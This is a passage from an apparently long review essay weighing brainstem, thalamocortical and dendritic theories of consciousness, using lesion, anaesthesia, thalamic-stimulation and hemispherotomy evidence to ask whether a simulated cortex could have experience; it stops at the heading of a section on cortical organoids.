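Christof Koch calls the deep brainstem nuclei "enablers" of consciousness "but not content-providers", a description that Solms quotes and disputes in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* argues instead that the upper brainstem generates consciousness and the cortex provides it with information. Part of the evidence comes from Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, whose patients remained conscious while surgeons removed large areas of cortex, sometimes a whole hemisphere, under local anaesthetic. Damage to the upper brainstem ended consciousness quickly and completely.

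That contrast is less informative than it seems. The patients still had a good deal of cortex, and a small injury can do more harm in the brainstem because many pathways run close together there. A computer would show the same contrast, since a fault in one memory chip may ruin only a file, but cutting the power cable stops everything.

The difficulty is easy to state in terms of probability. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only as far as it is more likely on the first than on the second. Here the relevant ratio is

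Brainstem damage can cause coma either because the brainstem is part of the experience or because it only keeps the rest of the brain running. Coma after such damage supports the first view over the second only to the extent that it is more likely if the first view is true.

Both hypotheses give coma a probability close to 1 if the damage is in the right place, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also close to 1. Studying more coma patients can locate the critical cells more precisely, but it barely changes the odds between the hypotheses. Switching the same cells off with a drug has the same limitation. Stopping the heart also ends consciousness within seconds, even though nobody thinks experience happens in the heart.

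*Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the brainstem view as clearly a minority view in research on humans, but says the evidence does not rule it out. The lesion studies do leave it open.

### Observations that could decide

The most direct test would be to replace the brainstem's signals and see whether experience returned. Suppose a patient had lost the upper brainstem, and doctors supplied the cortex with artificial arousal signals. If the patient could then describe colours, aches and moods through an implant that decoded speech from the cortex, that would strongly suggest that the brainstem only keeps the cortex active. If the cortex became fully active and the patient reported nothing, that would suggest that the brainstem contributes to the experience itself, but the evidence would be weaker because the artificial signals might be a poor substitute.

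Experiments on cats suggest that the forebrain can wake up without the brainstem below a cut through the midbrain. Some cats regained wakeful cortical rhythms and a daily cycle in the month after the cut, and stimulating the basal forebrain in such cats also activated the cortex. But the cut severs most of the pathways through which a cat could show that it felt anything, and it leaves the forebrain attached to the hypothalamus, which midbrain theorists count among the structures essential for consciousness. Researchers have also roused anaesthetised monkeys by stimulating the thalamus, but those monkeys still had a working brainstem.

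Another test would look for brainstem activity that tracks particular experiences. A structure that merely enables consciousness might dim all experience at once, but it shouldn't make a toothache worse while leaving the taste of coffee unchanged. If activity in the periaqueductal grey tracked how bad a pain felt while the relevant cortical activity stayed constant, it would be hard to maintain that the structure is only an enabler. Holding cortical activity constant is difficult in practice, so people who have lost the relevant cortex would make better subjects. This is why Michel's proposed test of restored pain is so useful.

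### The vegetative state

The vegetative state is also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome because patients have periods of wakefulness but show no awareness. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* distinguishes them from minimally conscious patients, who sometimes follow a command or track an object with their eyes.

Boly and colleagues stress that consciousness is absent in vegetative patients who have widespread damage to the cortex and thalamus, even when brainstem activity survives. If so, a working brainstem isn't enough for experience in an adult. They also report that among patients still vegetative a year after a head injury, 98 per cent had damage to the back of the corpus callosum, the fibres that join the two hemispheres. Damage to the frontal lobes did not predict who would recover. These findings fit the hot zone theory,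 although a blow violent enough to tear those fibres may also injure deeper structures.

Researchers disagree about whether damage to the cortex alone can cause unconsciousness. A standard clinical text lists "diffuse, bilateral destruction" of the cortex as a cause of coma. Coppola questions the cases behind that claim, because their metabolic or toxic causes could also have harmed deeper structures. One patient cited as support had lost the insulation around nerve fibres throughout the brain. A second clinical text calls the lack of cleaner evidence "surprising". Baron and Devor add that when a large cortical injury does cause coma, it is usually because rising pressure inside the skull has damaged the brainstem.

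War wounds provide some of the best evidence on cortical damage. Snider, Hsu and colleagues studied 171 Vietnam veterans who had survived penetrating head injuries (*Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, 2020). In 151 of them the damage was limited to the cortex and the fibres just beneath it, and no wound reached the dorsal brainstem. Even so, 107 of the 171 had lost consciousness, 16 of them for more than a day.

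No single location in the cortex predicted who would lose consciousness. The risk was higher for wounds in areas that, in healthy people, tend to become less active when the dorsal brainstem becomes more active. Snider and colleagues suggest that such a wound may release brainstem cells from inhibition, and that these cells then suppress the rest of the cortex. If they are right, a purely cortical wound can cause unconsciousness through its effect on the brainstem. But the doctors judged consciousness by whether the men responded to speech, and seizures or pressure may have contributed. The study also left out anyone who died or never recovered, so it can't establish what permanent loss of the cortex does.

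The vegetative state is still a problem for midbrain theorists. Merker answers that losing the cortex leaves the midbrain too inhibited to work. Midbrain theorists can also say that the patients feel something they can't express, and doctors do often misdiagnose the condition. Both explanations are possible, but if theorists use one or the other for every unresponsive patient, their theory becomes very hard to test. The evidence counts against the midbrain account, though less heavily than it would if there were known cases of adults who had lost only their cortex.

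### Language under anaesthesia

In 2026 researchers at Baylor College of Medicine and Rice University reported recordings from the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, in seven patients anaesthetised with propofol for epilepsy surgery (described in Isaacs-Thomas, 2026, *ICYMI*). One group of patients heard a series of tones with an occasional different one, and over ten minutes their neurons became better at distinguishing the tones. The other group heard a podcast, and different neurons responded to different types of speech. The activity also seemed to anticipate upcoming words.

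If these patients felt nothing, then a human brain can, at least in part, process language, make predictions and even learn without experience. Complex computation in a piece of brain would then be poor evidence that it feels anything. Technology Networks' *Unconscious Brains Can Still Process Language* reports the researchers' caution that they studied only one anaesthetic and one brain region, and that sleep or coma may be different.

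Alternatively, some of the patients may have had experiences. By Boly and colleagues' figures, people are conscious but unable to respond in about 20 per cent of cases under anaesthesia, or one or two patients in a group of seven. But such people are typically cut off from their surroundings, as dreamers are, so even they probably weren't listening to the podcast. Unconscious processing is the more likely explanation.

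The visual cortex also stays active under anaesthesia. Baron and Devor note that researchers made many of the classic discoveries about it, including the cells that respond to lines, in anaesthetised animals. A model that reproduced only those responses would reproduce activity that can apparently occur without experience, which is mildly reassuring. This reassurance doesn't extend to models of the later, feedback-dependent response in the primary visual cortex, which disappeared in monkeys under light anaesthesia. A model that included the feedback and simulated the input of an awake brain would resemble the anaesthetised cortex much less.

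## Waking anaesthetised monkeys through the thalamus: thalamocortical accounts

Thalamocortical accounts hold that experience needs working loops between the thalamus and the cortex. The best-known evidence for them comes from two macaques at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) passed a current through a small part of each anaesthetised monkey's thalamus. The monkeys opened their eyes, blinked and reached out with their arms, although they were still receiving the anaesthetic.

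### The Wisconsin experiment

The researchers aimed at the central lateral nucleus, a strip of cells three or four millimetres tall. They kept each monkey under isoflurane or propofol for at least two hours, then switched on the current for up to a minute at a time. They scored arousal from 0 to 10, with up to two points each for limb or face movements, mouth movements, body movements, eye opening, and changes in breathing or heart rate. Before stimulation the score was almost always 0 or 1, and they counted 3 or more as a success.

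At 50 pulses per second, 55 stimulations succeeded and 171 failed. The successes averaged only 4.7 out of 10, so the monkeys stirred but did not fully wake. Success depended on how close the electrodes were to the centre of the nucleus. "A millimeter out of position, and you dramatically reduce the effect," Michelle Redinbaugh said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Researchers wake monkeys by stimulating ‘engine’ of consciousness in brain*. At the sites that worked, 2, 10 or 200 pulses per second did not reliably rouse the monkeys. Some cells in the nucleus fire 40 to 50 times a second in an awake monkey, so the current may have worked by reproducing that firing rate.

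Stimulating two neighbouring nuclei, the mediodorsal and the centromedian, had less effect. The mediodorsal nucleus connects mainly to the prefrontal cortex. The centromedian nucleus connects strongly to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, and only weakly to the cortex. Redinbaugh and colleagues infer that activating either the prefrontal cortex or the striatum through these routes isn't enough to wake a monkey.

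They also recorded 845 neurons in the central lateral nucleus and in one frontal and one parietal area of the cortex. Forward signals, from earlier cortical areas to later ones, start mostly in the upper layers of the cortex, and feedback starts mostly in the deep layers. During sleep and under both anaesthetics, deep-layer neurons fired less than in waking, while firing in the upper and middle layers hardly changed. Successful stimulation raised deep-layer firing again in the parietal area. It also restored coordinated rhythms between the upper and deep layers of each area, along the forward route between areas, and along the feedback route from the deep frontal layers to the upper parietal ones.

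Since the monkeys had no task, Redinbaugh and colleagues argue that this communication between frontal and parietal areas contributes to experience and doesn't merely prepare a report. This is a reasonable argument against the report explanation, but the arousal scale measures movement, reflexes and breathing, and patients in a vegetative state also open their eyes. Coppola, who reviewed three such monkey studies, notes that the researchers don't comment on how far the behaviour reflects awareness as well as arousal.

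### Other stimulation experiments

Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, found that cortical neurons in monkeys under propofol fired in bursts about once a second, with near silence in between. Stimulating the central thalamus reversed this pattern and roused the monkeys. The monkeys were on a reduced maintenance dose of propofol during stimulation, which presumably made them easier to wake.

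A French team led by Jordy Tasserie and Béchir Jarraya came closer to testing awareness. In awake monkeys and people, a break in a regular series of sounds activates a wide network of cortical areas, and anaesthesia abolishes that response. The CEA's *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* reports that stimulating the central thalamus restored the response in deeply anaesthetised monkeys. Stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus, the control site, did not wake them. But *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that the team never ran the sound test while stimulating the control site. It's therefore unclear whether the restored response was specific to the central thalamus.

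Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, applied a measure of integrated information, averaged over all pairs of brain regions, to brain scans from stimulated macaques. For each pair, the measure is roughly how much the two regions' joint past predicts about their future beyond what each region's past predicts about its own future. Anaesthetics lowered it in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, except for one drug combination in mice. It rose again when people woke naturally and when thalamic stimulation woke the macaques.

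They then built a computer model of the macaque brain, and stimulating its central thalamus raised the measure there too. *Restoring signatures of consciousness by thalamic stimulation in a whole-brain model* (Pérez-Ordoyo, Tasserie and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same idea. Hardly anyone would say that these models woke up. A measure can be a good sign of waking in a living brain and still be weak evidence about whether a simulation feels anything.

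Stimulating the central thalamus can reduce consciousness as well as restore it. In *Frequency-selective control of cortical and subcortical networks by central thalamus*, researchers used light to drive central thalamic cells in sleeping rats. At 40 or 100 pulses per second, most of the rats woke and explored. At 10 pulses per second, four of seven froze, as if having an absence seizure, and then went back to sleep. Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, likewise reduced consciousness in macaques by stimulating the central lateral nucleus.

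There is less evidence from people, but they can describe what happens. *Electrophysiological Brain Connectivity and Subjective States Evoked by Electrical Stimulation* (2026) reports that currents in the middle of the human thalamus change conscious experience. Coppola describes a surgical patient who stopped responding when doctors stimulated the fibres between the thalamus and the posterior cingulate cortex. Each time the patient came round, they said they had been "in a dream", though an observer scoring only movement would have recorded a loss of consciousness.

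### What the thalamus does besides relaying the senses

The thalamus is a collection of nuclei with different connections. In vision, the main steps are these:

1. The lateral geniculate nucleus receives signals from the eye and passes them to the middle layers of the primary visual cortex. Researchers call it a first-order nucleus, because its main input comes from outside the cortex.
2. The cortex processes the signals. Cells in its deep layers send the results to higher-order nuclei in the thalamus, such as the pulvinar.
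3. The higher-order nuclei send signals on to other cortical areas, and so affect how strongly those areas influence one another.
4. The intralaminar nuclei, which include the central lateral nucleus, receive signals from the brainstem's arousal system. They connect widely with the upper and deep layers of the cortex and help to keep the deep layers firing.

The higher-order nuclei send the cortex more than a second copy of visual information. *Higher order thalamic input to cortex selectively conveys state* compared two inputs to a later visual area in mice. Earlier cortical areas sent detailed visual information, while the higher-order thalamus mostly sent information about the animal's state. *Higher-order thalamic bursts are drivers of attention control* (2026) found that rapid bursts of firing in the pulvinar of macaques varied with attention and predicted how the monkeys would behave.

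Hopkins, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers*, separated two of these functions in 27 people. Compared with a sham session, ultrasound meant to suppress the central thalamus slowed participants' reactions by about 9 milliseconds, raised the odds of a lapse in attention by 64 per cent, and made them miss more targets on both sides of the screen. Ultrasound aimed at the pulvinar mainly affected responses to targets on the side opposite the stimulation. The effects were small and the participants stayed awake throughout, so the results support a role for the central thalamus in alertness much better than a role in producing experience.

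### Recordings during seeing

Activity in the thalamus differs between a faint image that an alert person sees and one the same person misses, which suggests that it does more than keep people awake. Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, recorded from the thalamus as well as the prefrontal cortex in the experiment with faint patterns and delayed answers described earlier.

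According to SciTechDaily, activity in the intralaminar and medial nuclei differed between seen and missed patterns earlier and more strongly than activity in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex did. Activity in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex also became synchronised as perception began. Fang and colleagues concluded that these nuclei act as a gate. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the original study, wrote in a later letter, *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications*, that the study had overturned the traditional view of the thalamus as a relay.

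That's too strong, because the comparison was with the prefrontal cortex, and a hot-zone theorist would want to know what the visual cortex was doing. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reports that, in the study of faint faces described earlier, the thalamic difference came after an early scalp signal associated with seeing and before a later one. Both results would fit if the visual cortex responded first, then the central thalamus, then the prefrontal cortex. PsyPost's *neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* notes that medical needs determined where the electrodes went, so the study may have missed important regions.

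The neuroscientist Liad Mudrik told Scientific American (2025) that the task may have tracked attention to the patterns rather than experience of them. Recordings from six other patients make this worry more serious. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* found that the rhythm of the thalamus before an image appeared predicted whether these patients would detect it. A thalamus in a receptive phase could help a signal get through without being part of the resulting experience.

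According to The Psychologist, Fang and colleagues suggest that the cortex contributes to consciousness alongside the thalamus, supplying what they call "the richness of conscious experience".

### Dendritic integration theory

Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum propose a more exact role for the thalamus, at the level of single cells. A layer 5 pyramidal neuron has its cell body deep in the cortex and one long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches almost to the surface. Input near the base of the cell comes mostly from the senses and from earlier cortical areas. Input at the top comes from later areas and from higher-order thalamus, and carries context, such as what the animal expects. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* describes the top input as raising or lowering the cell's response to its base input.

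According to dendritic integration theory, information becomes conscious only if these two streams combine inside the cell and the result reaches the higher-order thalamus, which sends signals back to the tops of the same kind of cells. The thalamus also controls whether the top of a cell can influence its base. If the top can't, the cortex may keep processing signals, but without experience. In *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) predict from this view that cortical processing that doesn't involve layer 5 pyramidal neurons is always unconscious.

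In 2020 Suzuki and Larkum published the experiment that best supports the theory. They used light to excite the tops of these cells in mice. When the mice were awake, this made the cell bodies fire rapidly. Under several different anaesthetics, the signal from the top no longer reached the cell body. In awake mice, silencing a higher-order thalamic nucleus that deals with touch, or blocking certain receptors along the dendrite, had the same effect. This would explain why the visual cortex of an anaesthetised animal still responds to lines: the input at the base still works, and only the influence of context is lost.

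Larkum's group also trained mice to lick when they felt a very weak touch on a whisker. Activity at the tops of these cells predicted which touches the mice would respond to, and boosting it sometimes made them lick when nothing had touched them. Aru and his co-authors take these false alarms to be illusions of touch. But the boost may simply have made the mice readier to lick, and the same uncertainty about the criterion for responding complicates blindsight. Layer 5 cells are also the main route out of the cortex to the thalamus, striatum and brainstem, so their activity should predict behaviour whether or not it is related to experience.

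Another difficulty is that the mice were still awake when Suzuki and Larkum silenced the thalamic nucleus. The theory can allow for this because the nucleus serves only part of the cortex, so the mice may have lost only conscious touch. But the experiment measured cells, not what the mice could feel. Aru and his co-authors admit that nobody knows whether the thalamus can control the coupling in one small patch of cortex at a time, which it would have to do to select particular contents.

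### Switch, loop or sole site

These findings fit three different views of the thalamus.

The thalamus could be a switch for wakefulness. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* attributes this view to Crick and Koch, who gave the higher-order thalamus an enabling role like that of the brainstem. The thalamus can't be the only switch, because the rats that lost nearly all of theirs still slept and woke normally. But a brain can have more than one, and the route through the basal forebrain is an obvious candidate for the other. If there are two switches, the view fits both the rats and the monkeys.

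The thalamus could be part of a loop that constitutes experience. *Interactions between phasic alerting and consciousness in the fronto-striatal network* credits Tononi and Gerald Edelman with an influential version, in which conscious perception goes with synchronised activity across large numbers of neurons in both the thalamus and the cortex. Dendritic integration theory belongs here too, since its defenders reject the idea that the thalamus merely enables experience. They have to say that the rats were awake but felt nothing, or almost nothing. Many researchers say the same about patients in a vegetative state, so the claim isn't absurd, but it is a real difficulty for the theory, and someone who already doubts the theory will find it easier to suppose that the rats felt something.

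The cats that lost all of their thalamus except the visual relay may be more informative. Their eyes were still connected to their cortex, but they had no higher-order thalamus. We can't infer much either way from such a cat being awake and moving. If it could recognise objects by sight and act on what it saw, that would be strong evidence against the loop view, though the view's defenders could still call the behaviour unconscious.

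Finally, the thalamus could be the sole site of experience. Min (2010), in *A thalamic reticular networking model of consciousness*, calls it "a primary candidate for the location of consciousness", but he also suggests that conscious perception may be embedded in thalamocortical networks, which is closer to the loop view. Others have proposed that synchronised activity in dendrites within the thalamus supports conscious perception. A defender could also cite the children with hydranencephaly as evidence, since most of them keep a thalamus as well as a midbrain. Still, this view has the least support of the three. It is false if the rats had any experience at all, and the stimulation experiments don't favour it over the loop view, because waking a monkey through its thalamus also changed its cortex.

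### What a simulated cortex would lack

Suppose a laboratory simulates the visual cortex and feeds it the signals the lateral geniculate nucleus would send while an animal watched a film. The model has no pulvinar or intralaminar nuclei.

If the thalamus is a switch, this model may lack nothing essential. As with the brainstem, a steady background input could replace it, and a modeller may add one just to get realistic firing rates. If the thalamus is part of a loop, the model lacks something essential, because signals enter from the relay and never return through higher-order nuclei. The laboratory would have to avoid restoring the loop in another form, such as a routine that reads the activity of the whole cortex and adjusts how strongly its areas affect one another. If the thalamus is the sole site of consciousness, neither the simulated cortex nor a stored list of incoming signals is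 cause for concern, though a detailed simulation of the thalamus might be.

Many models also treat each neuron as a single point that adds up all its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In dendritic integration theory, where an input arrives matters. A simplified version of the cell's response is

response = *b* × (1 + *g* × *a*)

where *b* is the input at the base, *a* is the input at the top, and *g* is the coupling that the thalamus controls. In an awake animal *g* might be 1. With *b* = 2 and *a* = 3, the response is 8. Under anaesthesia *g* falls to 0, and the response is 2 whatever the context. (Real cells are more complicated, since strong input at the top alone can make them fire.) An ordinary point neuron would compute something like *b* + *a*, with no separate place for context and nothing for the thalamus to control.

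On this theory, a model built from ordinary point neurons leaves out the mechanism that makes cortical processing conscious. This is useful but fragile reassurance that the model has no experience, because the mechanism doesn't need a realistic dendrite with thousands of branches. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes a network whose layer 5 neurons have just two compartments, one for the top and one for the cell body. The network's integrated information was highest when diffuse thalamic input drove synchronised bursts that varied over time. A modeller could also get the multiplication from a few extra point neurons, or by letting one signal scale the strength of all the feedback connections. Whether that counts as the same mechanism depends on whether the theory is about a kind of computation or a kind of cell, and its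 defenders mostly write about cells.

Other theories don't require this mechanism. Victor Lamme's theory requires feedback between cortical areas, which point neurons can carry. Leaving out the higher-order thalamus and the two-part neuron would therefore make experience much less likely if dendritic integration theory is right, but would do almost nothing to rule it out if Lamme's is.

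## A disconnected hemisphere in an awake patient

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherotomy, in which they cut the fibres that connect a large piece of diseased cortex, often a whole hemisphere, to the rest of the brain, including the thalamus and brainstem. Simulating the cortex alone isolates it in roughly the same way. The disconnected tissue stays in the skull with its blood supply, so it remains alive, but its seizures can no longer spread. Surgeons can also remove the hemisphere, but disconnecting it causes fewer complications.

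Patients are awake and conscious afterwards, thanks to the other hemisphere. They usually have weakness on one side of the body and lose half their visual field, but many do well. One boy later attended an ordinary high school and speaks three languages. The better-known split-brain operation is less drastic because it separates the hemispheres but leaves each connected to the thalamus, the brainstem and the body.

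### Islands of awareness

Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) ask in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* whether the disconnected hemisphere might have experiences of its own. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. Their other candidates are lab-grown brain organoids and whole brains kept alive outside the body. Researchers had already restored circulation and some cell activity in pig brains up to four hours after death, though the solution they used inhibited the neurons.

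People can have vivid experiences while almost completely cut off from the world, which makes the idea of a conscious isolated hemisphere less strange. This happens in dreams and in some patients under the anaesthetic ketamine. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, can paralyse people so completely that they seem brain-dead, yet some later recall having been vividly conscious. But unlike an isolated hemisphere, all these people still had a thalamus and a brainstem connected to their cortex, and they could describe the experience afterwards.

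Bayne and colleagues think the answer depends on whether the structures beneath the cortex are enabling or constitutive. An isolated hemisphere could be conscious only if they are enabling, whereas a whole brain outside the body might be conscious either way. Some of these structures may be enabling and others constitutive. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the brainstem's arousal system might be replaceable while the higher-order thalamus is not.

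### What the electrodes recorded

Five years later, the same three researchers helped write the first study to compare the electrical activity of such cortex in awake patients before and after surgery. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro et al., 2025) used clinical recordings from ten children treated at a hospital in Milan, who were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording. Six had suffered brain damage around birth from a lack of blood or oxygen, and four had malformed cortex. The second recording came 7 to 35 months after surgery. Each child was awake, lying down or sitting in a parent's arms, with 19 electrodes on the scalp. A neurologist removed every stretch that contained epileptic activity, which left at least three minutes per recording.

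The researchers measured two things. The first was slow-wave power, the strength of activity that repeats between 0.5 and 2 times a second. Such waves dominate deep sleep. The second was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of brain activity falls as its frequency rises. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the fall is close to a straight line:

log *P* = *a* + *b* × log *f*

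*P* is the power at frequency *f*, and the slope *b* is the spectral exponent. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter if *b* is −2 and to an eighth if *b* is −3, so a more negative exponent means that slow activity dominates more. Colombo and colleagues fitted the line between 0.5 and 20 cycles a second, leaving out peaks caused by regular rhythms. The exponent is useful here because damaged cortex may simply produce a weaker signal, and halving the power at every frequency changes *a* but not *b*.

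In earlier studies the exponent became more negative in deep sleep, under several anaesthetics and in the vegetative state. It also correctly indicated consciousness in some people who couldn't respond, such as those dreaming under ketamine.

| Change after surgery | Isolated cortex | Same area on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-wave power rose | 10 of 10 children | 9 of 10 children |
| Average size of the rise | 1.0 (*p* = 0.01) | 0.5 (*p* = 0.18) |
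| Exponent became more negative | 10 of 10 children | 5 of 10 children |
| Average size of the fall | 2.0 (*p* = 0.0001) | 0.6 (*p* = 0.11) |

The effect sizes are the average change divided by the standard deviation of the children's changes. By this measure, the effect on the exponent was very large. After surgery, the exponent was more negative on the isolated side in every child.

To interpret these values, the researchers compared them with recordings from 44 children without neurological problems who had taken a daytime nap. Sleep outside the rapid-eye-movement stage runs from N1, the lightest, to N3, the deepest. The connected cortex had values typical of wakefulness. The diseased cortex had values between those of wakefulness and N1 before surgery, and between those of N2 and N3 afterwards. In nine of the ten children, its value was then outside the range for waking children, and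 in the tenth it was lower than all but one of the waking children's values.

The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, but its activity didn't slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the isolated cortex slowed mainly because it had lost its subcortical input. That is probably right, but a modest slowing on the connected side would be easy to miss with only ten children, and slow-wave power did rise there in nine of them.

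### An isolated hot zone

In three of the ten children, the surgeons had disconnected only the temporal, parietal and occipital cortex of one hemisphere, which is roughly the posterior hot zone on that side. These cases are some of the most direct evidence of what the hot zone does when it is cut off from the rest of the brain. Its activity slowed in much the same way as that of the whole disconnected hemispheres.

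Hot-zone theorists can accept this result because they treat the brainstem's arousal signals as a background condition. In these children, the disconnected areas apparently did not become active enough to do without those signals, even after months or years. But there were only three children, and the tissue was diseased before surgery.

The seven whole hemispheres are a better test of the workspace theory than the posterior pieces, which have no frontal lobe. The theory requires both frontal and parietal circuits.

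### Brain scans that seem to disagree

Brain scans of isolated hemispheres look more normal than the electrical recordings do. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two boys, including the high-school student, about three years after surgery. Activity in each boy's two hemispheres was almost unrelated, as expected after the operation. Within the isolated hemisphere, however, activity still rose and fell together in areas that normally work together, including the networks for sight, hearing and movement, and the default network, which is especially active when people daydream or think about themselves.

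Blood flow in the isolated hemispheres was low, and shared blood vessels can make separate parts of the brain seem connected. In the younger boy, the isolated cortex appeared to be linked to the cerebellum, but this apparent link disappeared when the researchers removed the signal from a large vein. The networks within the hemisphere remained after the same correction.

The researchers also applied a computer program to the older boy's scan, which they had trained on brain-injured adults to distinguish minimally conscious patients from vegetative ones. It gave the isolated hemisphere a 65 per cent probability of belonging with the minimally conscious patients, and the healthy hemisphere 96 per cent. The first figure deserves little weight because the program could only class a hemisphere as minimally conscious or vegetative, even the healthy hemisphere of an awake teenager who speaks three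 languages. Blauwblomme and colleagues call the result only indicative.

Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied 26 patients and 24 healthy people. Because many of the disconnected hemispheres were badly damaged, they could analyse only eight. In these eight, activity in the main areas of the default-mode network still varied together. In a healthy brain, some other areas become less active when this network becomes more active, and that opposition was weaker in the disconnected hemispheres. Two patients had also been scanned before surgery, and in both, one network had become two separate ones after surgery.

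Bauer and colleagues conclude that, by having a default network, the isolated hemisphere meets a necessary but not a sufficient condition for consciousness. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because Colombo and colleagues note that the network can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences. They also note that it can persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, though Bauer and colleagues cite other studies in which it broke down under anaesthesia. If the network sometimes survives the loss of consciousness, finding it in an isolated hemisphere is weak evidence that the hemisphere is conscious.

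The scans and the electrical recordings can be compatible because they measure activity on different timescales. Bauer and colleagues looked at changes in blood oxygen that take between about 12 and 110 seconds, while a slow wave lasts at most a couple of seconds. The operation on the two boys also spared the long fibres within the hemisphere, so activity in the areas they join could rise and fall together over a minute even if the neurons in each area kept falling silent every second or so.

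### How much slow waves prove

There is good reason to associate slow waves with a lack of experience. During a slow wave, neurons fire for a moment and then go quiet together. These silences interrupt the two-way exchanges between areas that experience needs, according to many theories. Sleepers' reports partly support this association. In a large recent survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from N3 report no experience about 70 per cent of the time. A hemisphere in a state like deep sleep could therefore still have something like a dream.

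The isolated cortex wasn't quite in deep sleep, though. Its waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children, and it had no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates during sleep. "You can't really say it's 'sleep'," Seth told Scientific American in *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* (2026).

In one respect this difference makes experience less likely. Sleep researchers distinguish large, steep slow waves, which probably reflect arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus, from small, shallow ones that arise within the cortex. People are more likely to report a dream after the large, steep waves and no experience after the small, shallow ones. The waves in the isolated cortex resemble the small, shallow kind, although 19 electrodes are too few to be sure.

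However, slow waves do not always indicate unconsciousness. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite having very strong slow waves, and similar waves have appeared during some psychedelic states. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small area that is behaving as if awake. Surgeons have recorded from inside the skull of a patient with an isolated piece of frontal lobe and found slow waves along with a pattern typical of very deep anaesthesia, which is reassuring but comes from only one patient. Massimini told Scientific American that using slow waves as a proxy for unconsciousness is "not watertight". He and his co-authors conclude only that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced.

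A more direct test would use the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex the brain's electrical response is when a magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex. The response tends to be more complex in conscious brains, including dreaming ones. The Milan and Bonn researchers recommend trying this on isolated hemispheres, but stimulating epilepsy-prone cortex carries risks.

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, object that researchers set the index's threshold for consciousness by comparing it with people's reports and behaviour, and an island has neither. Bayne and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. Dreamers and ketamine patients can report only after they wake, and the index classified them correctly. This makes the index more credible for an isolated hemisphere, but the objection still has some force because all of those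 brains had their thalamus and brainstem attached.

### From isolated tissue to an isolated model

Even if the children's isolated cortex fell into something like sleep, it doesn't follow that a model of the visual cortex has no experience, because the two are isolated in different senses. The children's cortex had lost its connections and nearly all the input that used to arrive through them. A model without a thalamus or brainstem may still receive artificial signals in place of theirs.

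The activity of isolated cortex depends partly on how much of it remains connected to itself. In experiments on living tissue, researchers cut a 10 by 6 millimetre piece of cortex off from the rest of an animal's brain, and it produced only an occasional burst of activity, every 10 to 30 seconds or so. A 30 by 20 millimetre piece settled into slow waves about once a second.

Whether isolated cortex stays in a sleep-like rhythm also depends on chemistry. In *A Simplified In vitro Experimental Model Encompasses the Essential Features of Sleep*, Colombi, Tinarelli and colleagues (2016) grew cortical neurons in a dish, where they fired together in a slow, sleep-like rhythm. Adding carbachol, a drug that imitates the arousal chemical acetylcholine, broke up the rhythm. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* also reports that carbachol suppressed the slow oscillations.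 These cultures never had a brainstem, so a lack of subcortical structures doesn't by itself keep cortical cells in a sleep-like pattern. Bayne and colleagues had raised the possibility that replacing a disconnected hemisphere's lost input could likewise restore some form of consciousness.

The children's recordings therefore offer some reassurance that a model has no experience if it receives no substitute for the missing input and falls into the same cycle of firing and silence. They offer almost no reassurance if the model's neurons behave like an awake animal's, whether the modeller supplies artificial input or adjusts the neurons themselves to produce that behaviour.

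A waking pattern doesn't prove experience either. In *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (2020), researchers delivered arousal chemicals to the cortex of anaesthetised animals. The electrical activity became more complex whether or not the animals woke up. The simpler explanation is that cortical activity can look more awake without the animal being conscious, though some of the animals that didn't wake may have had experiences.

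The theories also disagree about what would happen if doctors restored a waking pattern in an isolated hemisphere. On the midbrain account, it would still feel nothing because it would have no midbrain. Dendritic integration theory gives the same answer because the hemisphere would lack the higher-order thalamus. On Lamme's theory, it might well start to see, since the feedback between its visual areas could resume. Electrical recordings alone couldn't settle which theory was right, and if the hemisphere did become conscious, it would have no way to report whether it was in pain.

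## Cortical organoids and proposed human bodies without a cortex

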